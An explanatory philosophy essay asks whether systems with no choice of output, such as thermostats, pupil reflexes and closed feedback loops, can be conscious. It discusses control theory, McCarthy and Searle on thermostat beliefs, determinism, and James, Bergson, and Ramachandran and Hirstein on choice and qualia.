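# Can a system with no choice of output be conscious? Thermostats, reflexes and closed feedback loops

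## How a thermostat works, and what is being asked about it

A thermostat keeps a room close to a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. Philosophers of mind use it as a standard example of a very simple system that picks up information about its surroundings and acts on it. Most people would say that it feels nothing, and one common explanation is that it has no choice, because the temperature and the mechanism together fix what it does next. Philosophers and scientists who study consciousness ask whether a lack of choice really rules out experience. The question also applies to many processes in human and animal bodies, which involve just as little choice.

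### The parts of a feedback loop

To an engineer, a thermostat and its heater make up a feedback control system. The first example in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, is a household furnace, and all feedback control systems have the same parts as that one. A sensor measures the air temperature. The set point is the temperature the loop should hold. A controller compares the two, usually by subtracting the reading from the set point to get an error. An effector (engineers more often say "actuator") then acts on the error. Here the effector is the furnace, which either burns gas or doesn't. The last part is the surroundings, here a house that gains heat from the furnace and loses it through the walls and roof. The sensor and the controller normally share the box on the wall that people call the thermostat.

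Control engineers use "output" for the quantity being controlled, so for them the output of a heating system is the temperature of the room. In arguments about consciousness, a system's output is what it does to its surroundings, which for a thermostat means turning the heater on or off. Only this second sense is relevant to whether a system has a choice of output.

A thermostat with a set point of 20 °C turns the heater on when the reading falls below 19.5, turns it off when the reading rises above 20.5, and otherwise leaves it as it was. If the room is at 18 °C on a winter morning, the heater comes on and the room warms. The heater stays on as the reading passes 19.5 and then 20, and goes off just past 20.5. The room then loses heat, and the heater stays off as the reading falls back through 20, until it drops below 19.5 and the cycle starts again.

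| Reading | Heater was off | Heater was on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19.5 °C | turns on | stays on |
| 19.5 to 20.5 °C | stays off | stays on |
| Above 20.5 °C | stays off | turns off |

Engineers put the gap there for a practical reason. With a single threshold at 20, a small draught or a little noise in the sensor could flip the heater on and off over and over. But the gap also gives the device a memory. At 20 °C on the way up the heater is on, and at 20 °C on the way down it is off, so the reading alone does not settle the output. Anyone who wanted to predict the heater at 20 °C would need one more fact, namely whether it was on or off a moment earlier. That fact has two possible values, and a record with two possible values is one bit. If *s* is the stored state (1 for on, 0 for off) and *T* is the reading, the whole rule is:

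- next *s* = 1 if *T* < 19.5
- next *s* = 0 if *T* > 20.5
- next *s* = *s* if 19.5 ≤ *T* ≤ 20.5

The third line is the memory. While the reading is inside the gap, the bit records which side of the gap the temperature was last on. It doesn't record how long ago that was or how cold the night has been.

Without the gap, two internal states would not be enough for this. In *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) give the thermostat as an example of a "minimal observer", the simplest thing that senses, updates an internal state and acts back on what it senses. They model it as a machine with two states, ON and OFF, and two inputs, Cold and Hot. Cold leads to ON and Hot leads to OFF from either state, so the latest input alone determines the next state. In the 20 °C device, the earlier state can also matter, but the reading and the one stored bit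 together still determine what the device does every time.

### Where the loop closes

A loop is closed when a system's output changes the quantity that the system senses, and so changes its next output. The heater warms the air, and the air warms the sensor. An electric toaster, the example in *Introduction to Control Systems*, is an open loop because it heats for the time set on its dial, regardless of the bread's colour.

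Pearson illustrates the difference with a simplified cruise control for a car. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph, so the speed is *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*, where *u* is the throttle angle and *w* the grade. An open-loop controller uses only the desired speed *r* and sets *u* = *r*/10. With *r* at 65, the car does exactly 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller also uses the measured speed and sets *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting that into the first equation gives *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101. The car now does about 64.4 mph on the flat, but the hill slows it by only about 0.05 mph. Feedback makes the car far less sensitive to hills without adding a decision. Both controllers follow a fixed formula, and the closed-loop formula includes the result of the controller's own earlier action as one of its terms.

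A feedback loop holds steady the quantity at its sensor, which may not be the quantity people care about. A thermostat near a fire will leave someone in another room cold, because the air around the sensor is warm enough. William Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, built a theory of behaviour on this feature. He argued that organisms control what they perceive, and that they vary their actions to cancel disturbances to it. On that view, a thermostat and an animal share a basic plan for control, but this similarity alone does not show whether a thermostat has an inner life.

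A thermostat's feedback loop runs from the switch through the heater, across the room and back to the sensor. On its own, the box on the wall contains only a one-way path from sensor to switch, plus the stored bit. Other loops close inside a device. A furnace's blower fan turns on and off with the temperature of the air inside the furnace, and an electronic thermostat can hold its bit by feeding the state of its switch back into its own comparison. Someone who asks whether "the thermostat" is conscious could therefore mean the wall box, the box with the heater, or the whole circuit including the room.

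### Feeling and believing

The word "conscious" has several meanings. Here it means phenomenal consciousness, or experience for short. A system has experience when there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in the state it is in. When a person walks into a cold room, receptors in the skin fire, blood vessels narrow, and the person may shiver. The cold also feels a certain way to the person. Philosophers call this felt quality a quale (plural qualia); the usual examples are the redness of red and the hurt of a pain.

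Conscious content is what an experience presents, as opposed to the fact that there is an experience. Two doctors might agree that a drowsy patient is experiencing something but disagree about whether it is pain, a voice or a dream. Similarly, one can ask whether a thermostat has any experience at all and, if it does, what that experience could present (warmth, cold or something with no human name). Someone might use the thermostat's lack of choice to argue against either the experience or the content, but showing that it has no definite content would not necessarily show that it has no experience.

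Whether a thermostat has beliefs is a separate question. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) claimed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that it has a few. His thermostat works like the one above, with a two-degree range in which it leaves the heat alone. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to it, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs or even whether the heat is on.

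That last omission seems odd at first, because whether the heat is on is the one thing that the 20 °C device stores. The explanation may be that McCarthy's thermostat sends a message to the furnace only when the room is too cold or too hot, in which case the furnace could store the last message. Either way, his description is incomplete, because "the room is OK" applies equally well whether the heater is on or off, so nobody could predict the heater's state from that belief alone.

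McCarthy held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person", and useful when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and admitted that he ascribed beliefs to thermostats partly to provoke. But he gave an example from his own house in which doing so had helped. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve and neither thermostat was at fault, but talking about mistaken beliefs had helped to lay out the possible faults. He would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows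 whether the room is too cold, so for him a belief does not need a working feedback loop.

The philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He replied that the study of mind begins from facts such as humans having beliefs and thermostats not having them, and that any theory with the opposite result is false. He said he was asserting this "without argument", but he did add some considerations. Beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and they have conditions under which they count as satisfied. In his view, a "hunk of metal on the wall" is not even a candidate for having them. He held that people speak as if it had beliefs because tools are extensions of human purposes, and that such talk is metaphor. Searle also thought that if McCarthy were right, mind would be everywhere, and a science of mind could no longer distinguish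 minds from thermostats and livers.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machines. He ascribed them only where doing so best expresses what someone knows about a system. This is sometimes true of a thermostat, as when one tells a child that a candle held under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared counting thermostats among systems with beliefs to counting 0 and 1 among the numbers, although nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member. McCarthy has the stronger argument about the scope of his claim, since his rules for ascribing belief favour economy and ascribe none to a stone. But he does not answer Searle's main complaint, which concerns whether the thermostat literally has the belief. Explaining when it helps to talk as if it did will not satisfy anyone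 who thinks that those are different things.

Neither man's case settles whether the thermostat feels anything. McCarthy explained awareness as belief in certain sentences, but someone could accept that the thermostat has all three beliefs he attributes to it and still deny that having them feels like anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a position on which a program could understand without being conscious, while a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding human language. Elshatlawy and colleagues call the thermostat an observer, but say that being a minimal observer does not entail consciousness.

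### Why people deny that it feels

A few philosophers, including David Chalmers, have taken seriously the idea that a thermostat has some very simple experience. Nearly everyone else denies it, and they give about four everyday reasons.

A thermostat may well be too simple to be conscious, but this is only a hunch until someone says how much complexity would be enough, and of what kind.

People also built the thermostat for their own purposes. The householder picks 20 °C and the device carries it out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws a general distinction between whatever sets a goal and the system it uses to reach that goal, and an ordinary thermostat is the second kind of thing. This is a fair point about whose goal it is, but it is much less clear why it should matter to feeling. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for a purpose, and hardly anyone doubts that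 sheepdogs feel.

A thermostat also isn't alive. Searle makes this point more carefully when he says that human understanding and perception depend on the causal powers of a certain biological structure. But he said it was an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff might have the same powers.

The remaining reason, and the one at issue here, is that a thermostat has nothing to decide. Unlike the complaints about its makers and materials, this reason concerns how a thermostat works. If it is a good reason, it should apply to any system that works the same way, including living ones. We can therefore look for systems that also lack choice but don't have the thermostat's other differences from conscious beings.

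When a bright light shines into someone's eye, the pupil narrows. The retina is the sensor and the muscles of the iris are the effector. The narrower pupil reduces the light reaching the retina, which is what triggered the response. This is a closed feedback loop made of living tissue, in a person who certainly has experiences. But the person cannot simply choose to keep the pupil from narrowing, and although they see the light, they ordinarily don't feel the narrowing. For this reason, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein used the reflex to argue that qualia accompany choice.

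## Five things that "no choice of output" can mean

The thermostat and the pupil both seem to have no choice of output, but that phrase can mean five things: the system does the same thing whatever happens, a rule determines what it does, it has only one goal, it can't hold back a response, or nothing else was physically possible. An argument from "no choice" to "no experience" could work for one of these meanings and fail for the others.

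### The five senses

A system has a constant output if it would do the same thing whatever its input. A switch stuck in the "on" position is an example, but a working thermostat is not, because it turns the heater on in some conditions and off in others. In a house too draughty ever to reach 20.5 °C, a working thermostat keeps the heater on all winter, just as a stuck switch would. The two differ only in what they would have done in a warmer room, and whether such an unused difference could matter to experience is a separate dispute.

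A system has a fixed response rule if its present input and stored state determine its output, though the output may vary as these change. The 20 °C thermostat has such a rule, and its stored state is a single bit. A person's stored state would have to include memories, moods and much else in the brain. If it included everything, saying that a person follows a fixed response rule would be very close to saying that determinism is true of that person. So this sense separates thermostats from people only if the rule has to be short.

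Breaking the rule doesn't produce a choice either. A thermostat with a loose wire might turn the heater on or off unpredictably at 18 °C, but nobody would say it had started to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives a similar example about people, from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Someone with a pack of cards (presumably face down) can pick out a card that is either red or black, but can't pick out a red one or a black one on request, even though either colour might come up.

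A system with only one goal has nothing to trade off. An ordinary thermostat, for example, doesn't balance warmth against the gas bill. Powers argued that as the people in a society become more numerous and more alike, fewer of their goals are free of conflict with other people's, until each person has only one possible set of goals and "all freedom of choice vanishes". But one goal can still leave a choice of means. Someone whose only aim is to catch a train might run, cycle or call a taxi. A system can also have several goals and no choice of response. A heating controller that balances warmth against the price of electricity by a formula has two goals but a fixed response rule.

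Some systems can't withhold or delay a response once it is triggered. People can stifle a yawn for a while, but they can't stop their pupils from narrowing, and nothing in a simple thermostat could stop the heater from coming on at 18 °C. A delay alone requires only a timer, though, like the one that makes many air conditioners wait a few minutes before restarting, to protect the compressor. Anyone who thinks holding back is relevant to experience probably means holding back for the sake of something else, such as another goal.

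In the remaining sense, a system has no choice of output because the complete physical state of the system and its surroundings allows only one outcome, however the system was built.

| Case | Constant output? | Fixed response rule? | Only one goal? | Unable to withhold or delay? | Only one possible future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch stuck on | Yes | Yes, but the input makes no difference | It has no goal | Yes | If determinism is true |
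| Working thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If determinism is true |
| Pupil | No | Roughly | Roughly | Yes | If determinism is true |
| Breathing | No | Roughly, when left to itself | No | No, for a minute or so | If determinism is true |
| Person deciding | No | None that anyone can state | No | No | If determinism is true |

The entries for the pupil include "roughly" because its size also changes when a person looks at something close or becomes excited. Breathing is the most mixed case, because it continues during sleep without any decision, but a person can speed it up, slow it down or stop it briefly to speak or swim. Every row has the same entry in the last column, which suggests that the property in that column can't explain why people feel things and thermostats don't.

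### Steady input and varying output

In Powers's theory, a control system holds its input steady by varying its output. A thermostat's input is the room temperature, so a steady temperature is evidence that the output has been changing. The idea that a thermostat has a fixed output probably comes from looking at the temperature instead.

In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, the neuroscientist Henry Yin (2013) illustrates this with made-up data for a thermostat. The room temperature stays nearly level while the output, measured by the utility bill, varies with the weather outside. He contrasts this with an electric fan, which controls its output and not its input. "Fixed output" describes the fan well but not the thermostat, because a fan on a fixed setting keeps turning at that setting however hot the room gets.

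With the cruise control described earlier, the closed-loop car travels at 64.4 mph on the flat with the throttle open about 6.4 degrees. On a 10% hill, the speed falls to about 63.9 mph and the throttle opens to about 11.4 degrees. The throttle angle rises by 77%, while the speed falls by less than 1%. A speedometer that showed only whole numbers would read 64 in both cases.

Yin goes further and says that no function can be found relating the thermostat's input to its output. That is too strong if it means that no rule connects them. The car's throttle follows the same formula on the flat and on the hill. The rule is hard to see from outside because good control keeps the input within a very narrow range, where tiny changes produce large changes in the output. An observer with coarse instruments might find no pattern, but the loop still has a fixed response rule, even though its output varies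 a lot.

Powers found the same arrangement in animals. A trained pigeon can walk in a figure of eight repeatedly, but its feet land in different places each time. If someone tips the cage, the steps change even more, but the figure stays the same. A rat trained to press a lever when a light comes on will move right if it is to the left of the lever and left if it is to the right. The same light leads to opposite movements that both end with the lever pressed. Powers concluded that organisms produce specific outcomes rather than specific actions.

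He also described a way to find out what a system is controlling. An observer works out how far a push would move something if nothing resisted, then pushes it and compares the actual movement. In his example, a sideways force of 1 kilogram should raise a soldier's relaxed arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical. If the soldier is standing at attention, the arm moves only about 1 degree. The muscles push back with almost the same force, even though the arm looks as if it is doing nothing.

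This is enough to reject the claim that a working feedback loop has a constant output, but it isn't evidence that the loop has a choice in any of the other senses. The heater follows the same rule throughout, and its activity varies because the weather does.

### How to count outputs

Powers's pigeon does one thing if an observer describes it as walking in a figure of eight, and many things if the observer describes the steps. The number of outputs other systems have also depends on the description. A thermostat has one output if we say that it regulates the heater, two if we say that it turns the heater on or off, and far more if we include how long the heater stays on. If the heater can be either on or off in each minute of an hour, there are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns, or about a billion billion. The temperature of the house would rule out most of them in practice, but far more than two would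 remain.

The pupil responds in only one way, by changing size, but it can take many sizes. A young adult's pupil ranges from about 2 millimetres across in bright light to about 8 in the dark. That range contains seven outputs if we measure to the nearest millimetre and 61 if we measure to the nearest tenth, though the pupil's abilities are the same in both cases.

A better count might be the number of quantities that can vary independently, which engineers call degrees of freedom. The size of the pupil is one such quantity, no matter how finely someone measures it. The second eye doesn't add another, since a light shone into one eye normally narrows both pupils. A hand has many more, because its fingers can bend in different combinations. This fits the intuition that a hand offers more choice than a pupil. But we still can't tell from the count whether anything selects among the values,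 because a robot hand running a fixed programme also has many degrees of freedom.

Someone who says that the pupil has "only one output" could therefore mean that it has one degree of freedom, or that any given amount of light leads to only one size. The second claim means that the pupil has a fixed response rule, which would also be true of a system with thousands of outputs if each input led to only one of them. And if the number of outputs depends on how finely an observer measures them, we can't tell from that number alone whether a system has experience, because measuring a system more finely doesn't make it start to feel something.

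### Why determinism cannot separate thermostats from people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines determinism as the thesis that the facts of the past, together with the laws of nature, entail every truth about the future. If determinism is true, only one future is possible at any moment. A thermostat at 18 °C then has only one possible output, which might sound like a good reason to say it feels nothing.

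Determinism applies to everything, including brains. If it is true, a person choosing between soup and salad also has only one possible future. Anyone who says that consciousness requires more than one physically possible output must therefore accept that, if determinism is true, nobody is conscious. People plainly are conscious, so the requirement would make that fact alone enough to refute determinism, and it is much more likely that the requirement is wrong.

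If determinism is true, neither people nor thermostats have this kind of alternative. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the best current science suggests that determinism is probably false. But if the reason is quantum chance, there is quantum chance in the metal of a thermostat too, so strictly speaking the thermostat also has more than one possible future.

One reply is that people have a special kind of freedom that is neither determinism nor chance. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Roderick Chisholm (1964) argued that when someone acts responsibly, the person, and not any earlier event, causes at least one event, presumably in the brain. He held that among inanimate objects only events cause events, which would distinguish people from thermostats. However, Chisholm was trying to explain how people can be responsible for what they do, and they aren't responsible for most of what they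 feel. Someone who stubs a toe does not cause the pain by an act of will. We would need a separate reason to think that only a being with this power could be in pain.

Even for responsibility, philosophers dispute whether alternatives are necessary. In a case based on one that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to make Jones do it if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate about this argument is unresolved. If it is this hard to show that responsibility requires physically open alternatives, we have little reason to assume that experience does.

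### What would have happened otherwise

"Could have done otherwise" also has a reading that is compatible with determinism, which Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace from David Hume in 1748 to A. J. Ayer in 1954. On this reading, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if a certain condition had been different, usually what she wanted, chose or tried to do. This counterfactual can be true even if earlier events made it impossible for the condition to be different.

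Ayer (1954), in *Freedom and Necessity*, used the reading to distinguish an ordinary thief from a kleptomaniac. Both men's actions may have causes, but the ordinary thief would have left the goods alone if he had resolved to, while the kleptomaniac would have stolen them whatever he resolved. Ayer added that a free action must be voluntary in the way that the kleptomaniac's is not, and that nobody may have compelled the person to choose it. He thought that having a cause doesn't by itself make an action unfree, because a cause doesn't force the action as a person with a pistol does.

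A thermostat has alternatives under a similar test. At 18 °C, with the set point at 20, it turns the heater on. If the reading had been 21, it would have turned the heater off. It would also have turned the heater off at 18 if the set point had been 15, with the same half-degree margins. A switch stuck on would have left the heater on in both cases. So if having alternatives just means that the output would have been different with a different input or aim, the thermostat has them and only the broken switch lacks them.

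A natural objection is that this reading gives alternatives to far too many things. Chisholm pointed out that a dam that breaks in a flood would have stayed intact if there had been no flood, and nobody thinks the dam had a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities separates dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, from abilities, which relate an agent to an action. The conditional reading usually requires the agent to try or choose, and a thermostat does neither.

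Unlike the dam, the thermostat has a set point. Powers thought that this was enough for a purpose, and he deliberately left consciousness out of his account of purpose. But the householder picks the thermostat's set point, whereas an organism's targets, as Yin notes, are its own. That may be a reason to deny that the thermostat acts for itself. However, if we define "trying" as something only a mind can do, then the thermostat has no alternatives because it has no mind, and it would be circular to use its lack of alternatives to explain why it has no mind.

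Chisholm objected that the conditional reading leaves out whether the person could have chosen differently. Even if a man would not have fired a gun had he chosen not to, Chisholm argued, he could not have done otherwise if he was incapable of making that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism gives a similar example. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond Labrador puppy or a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she couldn't have wanted to, so it seems wrong to say that she was able to pick it up.

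The entry treats examples like this as decisive against the traditional conditional reading, but not as proof that determinism rules out alternatives. The same objection rules out the thermostat's alternatives that depended on a different set point, because a thermostat set to 20 cannot set itself to 15. But if determinism is true, earlier causes also fixed what people want, so unless the objection is limited to unusual cases such as Danielle's, it rules out everyone's alternatives and no longer distinguishes thermostats from people.

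Philosophers have looked for accounts of ability that avoid this problem. In an outline dated January 2001, David Lewis proposed that someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is something that would prevent the action and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". This may not apply to thermostats, but the result is odd if it does. At 25 °C with the heater off, the warmth of the room prevents the thermostat from turning the heater on, and would still do so if the room were slightly cooler. At 19.6 °C with the heater off, a small draught would be enough to make it turn the heater on. The thermostat would then be able to turn the heater on at 19.6 °C but not at 25 °C. It is hard to believe that it could also gain or lose experience as the room cools.

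The people in these examples are also all conscious. Danielle presumably sees the blond puppy, and a kleptomaniac may be painfully aware of stealing. Being unable to do otherwise on one occasion doesn't remove a person's experience of it. Someone who thinks experience requires choice could reply that Danielle has many other choices in her life, while a thermostat only ever operates its switch.

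## Choice as the mark of consciousness: James, Bergson, Ramachandran and Hirstein

Danielle has a lifetime of other choices, while a thermostat has only one switch to operate. This difference matters only if experience has something to do with choosing. Several writers have thought that it does, because in their view consciousness helps a creature choose and fades when there is nothing to choose between.

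### Hesitation and habit

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the American psychologist William James argued against the "conscious automaton" theory, which the biologist Thomas Huxley had made popular. The theory holds that the nerves and brain produce all of a person's behaviour, and that feelings accompany this process without affecting it. James replied that consciousness probably has a use, because it evolved slowly, as useful organs do. To find that use, he looked for a defect in complicated brains that consciousness could correct.

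A simple nervous system does a few things dependably. A human brain can respond to very slight differences in a situation, but James thought this sensitivity would make it unreliable, as likely to do a crazy thing as a sane one if left to itself. He compared its behavior to throws of dice and proposed that consciousness loads the dice by strengthening the nerve processes that serve the creature's interests and inhibiting the others.

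Part of James's evidence was that people are more aware of some actions than of others. He wrote that consciousness is intense only when nerve processes are "retarded or hesitant", and is at its minimum when nerve action is rapid or certain. Someone about to attempt a dangerous leap is agonisingly conscious, while someone tying a shoelace barely notices it. He repeated the claim in nearly the same words in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and said that in rapid, habitual action consciousness "sinks to a minimum".

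A minimum can be above zero, and he did not say that having only one possible action would abolish feeling. He already took these creatures to be conscious and was describing how strongly they feel things.

James also used "choice" for more than choosing what to do. He called the senses organs of selection, because each responds only to certain movements in the outer world. When someone looks at a square table from an angle, the image in the eye has two acute and two obtuse corners, but the person sees a square, because the mind picks one of the many possible views as the real shape. Four men who make the same tour of Europe may come home with different memories, one of costumes and pictures, another of prices and drains. None of these selections has to change anything in the person's surroundings. A creature that could do only one thing to the world might still be selecting all the time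 in this sense, so James's theory gives no reason to deny it experience merely because it has no choice of output.

If sense organs select, a thermometer seems to select too, since it responds to heat and ignores sound. In a footnote, James addressed a similar worry about a magnet that draws iron filings out of a heap of iron and brass. He denied that the magnet chooses, because there is no proof that the brass filings appeal to it at all, whereas in a real comparison both things do. A thermostat is a harder case than a magnet because it compares its reading with a set point. He thought that a drop of water would need "a process not commonly thought of as physical" to compare its present state with an absent one. But a thermostat compares the present temperature with an absent one, the set point, by ordinary physical means.

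James would probably have answered that the thermostat has no stake in the result. He wrote that matter has no ideals, and that a locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge as cheerfully as to any other destination. This may be a good reason to deny that thermostats feel, but it rests on their lack of interests rather than their lack of choice.

The evidence from hesitation is also weaker than it looks. Someone lying in a hot bath may feel the warmth intensely without hesitating over anything. And people often can't remember what they did out of habit, so we can't easily tell whether they experienced little at the time or quickly forgot what they experienced.

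James himself raised the most awkward case, which is breathing. Normal breathing produces hardly any feeling, but blocking it produces agony. He imagined an opponent arguing from this that feeling is a mere symptom of a blocked nervous discharge. He replied that this might be true of an old habit such as breathing, but not of hesitant acts. He added that some pains and pleasures, such as those of hunger and sleep, are unconnected with nerves discharging into muscles, and that breathing may have become automatic under the guidance of feeling. These replies defend the usefulness of feeling, but they don't support the idea that feeling grows with choice. A suffocating person has almost no options and is hardly weighing them, but the feeling is about as intense as any.

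### Consciousness reduced to nothing

The French philosopher Henri Bergson made a stronger claim than James in *Creative Evolution* (1907; English translation 1911). He described consciousness as a light that plays around the actions a creature could perform besides the one it does. He held that consciousness is intense when many actions are equally possible and the creature is still deliberating, and "reduced to nothing" when the action performed is the only one possible, as in sleepwalking.

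He put this as a subtraction. The consciousness of a living being is the "arithmetical difference" between its potential and its real activity:

consciousness = potential activity − real activity

If a creature can do only what it is already doing, the two quantities are equal and their difference is zero. Bergson gave no units for either quantity, so we can't calculate anything with the formula, but it explains his distinction between two kinds of unconsciousness. A falling stone has no consciousness at all, like a zero from the start. A sleepwalker, or someone acting out of habit, is more like five minus five. They have a representation of the act, but the act fits it so exactly that no room remains for awareness. Bergson's evidence was that awareness may return when something obstructs the act. For example, someone may climb a familiar staircase without noticing it until they step on a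 stair that isn't there. He held that the obstacle adds nothing and only "removes a stopper".

On this account, a lack of choice explains why the sleepwalker is unconscious, but not why the stone is. The stone can also do only one thing, but it never had any consciousness for its fall to cancel. So before we can say that a thermostat feels nothing because it has no choice, we have to show that it resembles the sleepwalker rather than the stone.

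If the thermostat resembles the sleepwalker, an obstacle ought to wake it. Suppose someone cuts the wire to the heater on a cold night. The thermostat keeps calling for heat while the room drifts further from the set point. That looks like a growing difference between potential and real activity, yet few people would conclude that the thermostat is starting to feel something. Bergson could reply that it has no representation of a warm room for the failure to uncover. But then the missing representation explains why the thermostat is unconscious, and its lack of choice again does not.

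Bergson thought that an obstacle could increase consciousness, even though obstacles usually take options away. His "potential activity" must therefore include actions that a creature represents but can't carry out. A completely paralysed person who vividly imagined getting up and leaving would have a great deal of potential activity and no real activity. By Bergson's formula, that person should be very conscious despite having no choice of output.

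### Three laws and their cases

In *Three Laws of Qualia* (1997), Ramachandran and Hirstein made output part of an explicit test for consciousness. They began with the blind spot, the small patch of each eye's view that falls where the optic nerve leaves the eye and nothing detects light. If a yellow ring is placed so that its hole falls inside the blind spot, the viewer sees a solid yellow disc. When several rings are in view, that one stands out. Ramachandran and Hirstein took this to show that the viewer really sees yellow in the middle and isn't just ignoring a gap.

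They compared the yellow with a finger that is partly hidden behind another finger. The viewer assumes that the hidden part is there, but can also suppose that a malicious scientist has stuck two half-fingers on either side. Nobody can change their mind about the yellow in this way. From this and other examples they drew three "laws", named with apologies to Isaac Newton:

- **Irrevocable input.** People can't decide to have a different quale. They can't choose to see a sunset as green or to feel a pain as an itch.
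- **Flexible output.** What people can do in response to a quale is open-ended.
- **Short-term memory.** The representation lasts long enough for people to use it in making a decision.

Ramachandran and Hirstein thought that the three features of qualia go together because qualia serve decisions. A fixed starting point prevents endless hesitation. If something is 90% certain to be red, it is better to treat it as red and act than to keep reconsidering. Beliefs and mental images stay open to revision, so they have only weak qualia. This is also useful, because someone who could feel full by imagining a meal might never eat one. Short-term memory then keeps the percept available while the person decides what to do.

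Ramachandran and Hirstein saw that their first law was not enough by itself. If someone shines a light into the eye of a patient whose coma isn't too deep, the pupil narrows, although they say the patient is not aware of the light. The patient cannot revoke this response, just as a healthy viewer cannot revoke the yellow disc. They proposed that the pupil's response lacks qualia "because there is only one output available", whereas the viewer who sees yellow has "the luxury of choice".

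Ramachandran and Hirstein's next case is a pinprick. The person pulls away immediately and feels pain a couple of seconds later. They say that pulling away involves no qualia, and its pathway has a fixed output. The pain is just as irrevocable, but the person can choose how to respond to it, for example by putting medication on the wound or running away from whatever caused it. They call this striking evidence for their view, because the same stimulus leads to two streams of processing and only the flexible one involves qualia.

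Ramachandran and Hirstein also considered states that can settle in either of two ways. A viewer can see a well-known ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. There are only two percepts, but each has endless implications for what the viewer might think or do. Circuits in the spinal cord can also have two stable states, but those have finite implications. A thermostat with one stored bit is bistable too, but by this reasoning that would not give it qualia, because the "on" state only makes the heater run.

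The honeybee's waggle dance was a test of how far the laws reach beyond people. Ramachandran and Hirstein described the dance as communicating a memory of an episode, which in a person would be at least partly conscious. They denied that the bee's memory is conscious, on the ground that it is available for only "one (or two) outputs". (Whether bees really use it so narrowly is a question for experiments.)

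Ramachandran and Hirstein's remaining case was a brain-damaged patient who could turn an envelope to fit a slot without consciously seeing the slot's orientation. If the lights went out just before he posted the envelope, he lost this ability almost at once. They inferred that one visual pathway guides the hand in "a tightly closed loop", with no memory, no qualia and no part in making choices, and they predicted that this pathway would fail if there were two slots to choose between.

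| Case | Irrevocable? | Open-ended output? | Lasts in memory? | Qualia, on their account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow in the blind spot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pain after a pinprick | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden part of a finger | No | Not stated | Not stated | Weak at most |
| Pupil of a coma patient | Yes | No | Not stated | No |
| Pulling away from a pin | Yes | No | Not stated | No |
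| Bistable spinal circuit | Not stated | No | Not stated | No |
| Memory behind the bee's dance | Not stated | No, one or two | Yes | No |
| Vision guiding the hand | Not stated | No | No | No |

Ramachandran and Hirstein didn't apply all three laws to every case, but wherever they denied qualia to a reflex, a circuit or an insect's memory, they appealed to the second law, which requires flexible output. A thermostat would fail that law too. It arguably satisfies the other two, because it can't decide to read the temperature differently and it keeps its one bit for as long as the reading stays between its on and off thresholds. So if their account rules out feeling in a thermostat, it does so by requiring flexible output.

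A closed loop rules out neither memory nor consciousness. Ramachandran and Hirstein thought that a pathway with constantly refreshed input needs no memory, which may be true of the pathway that guides the hand. But a thermostat is part of a closed loop and stores one bit of information. Someone threading a needle also forms a closed loop, through the eyes, by watching the thread, moving it and watching again, and is fully aware of the thread throughout.

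### The argument, premise by premise

We can set out the reasoning behind the second law like this:

1. The pupil's response to light and the withdrawal from a pin involve no qualia.
2. Each of these processes has only one output.
3. Seeing the yellow disc and feeling the pain do involve qualia, and each leaves the person many possible responses.
4. The difference in the number of outputs explains the difference in qualia.
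5. So in any creature whatever, a process with only one output, or only a few, has no qualia.

Most people would grant the first premise, since nobody reports feeling anything in the reflex itself. But this shows only that the *person* doesn't feel it. James noted that some writers of his time had argued from the unconscious spinal cord up to the brain, and others from the conscious brain down to a fainter consciousness in the cord. "All arguments from continuity work in two ways", he wrote. Still, we could hardly study consciousness if we first had to rule out hidden feelings in every reflex, so it seems fair to accept the premise.

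The second premise is less clear. A pupil can take many sizes, and a cook who picks up a hot dish can often hold on long enough to put it down. If "one output" only means that a fixed rule determines the response, a whole human brain may fit that description too. More charitably, the premise means that the signal has only one *use*. The signal from the eye to the iris muscles only sets the size of the pupil, whereas the viewer who sees yellow can name the colour, reach for the disc, compare it with a lemon or mention it the next day.

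This reading explains the examples well, but it weakens the connection with choice. A signal could be available for many uses while a fixed rule determined which one occurred each time. Ramachandran and Hirstein would then have shown that conscious information is widely available in the brain, but not that the creature must have anything left to decide.

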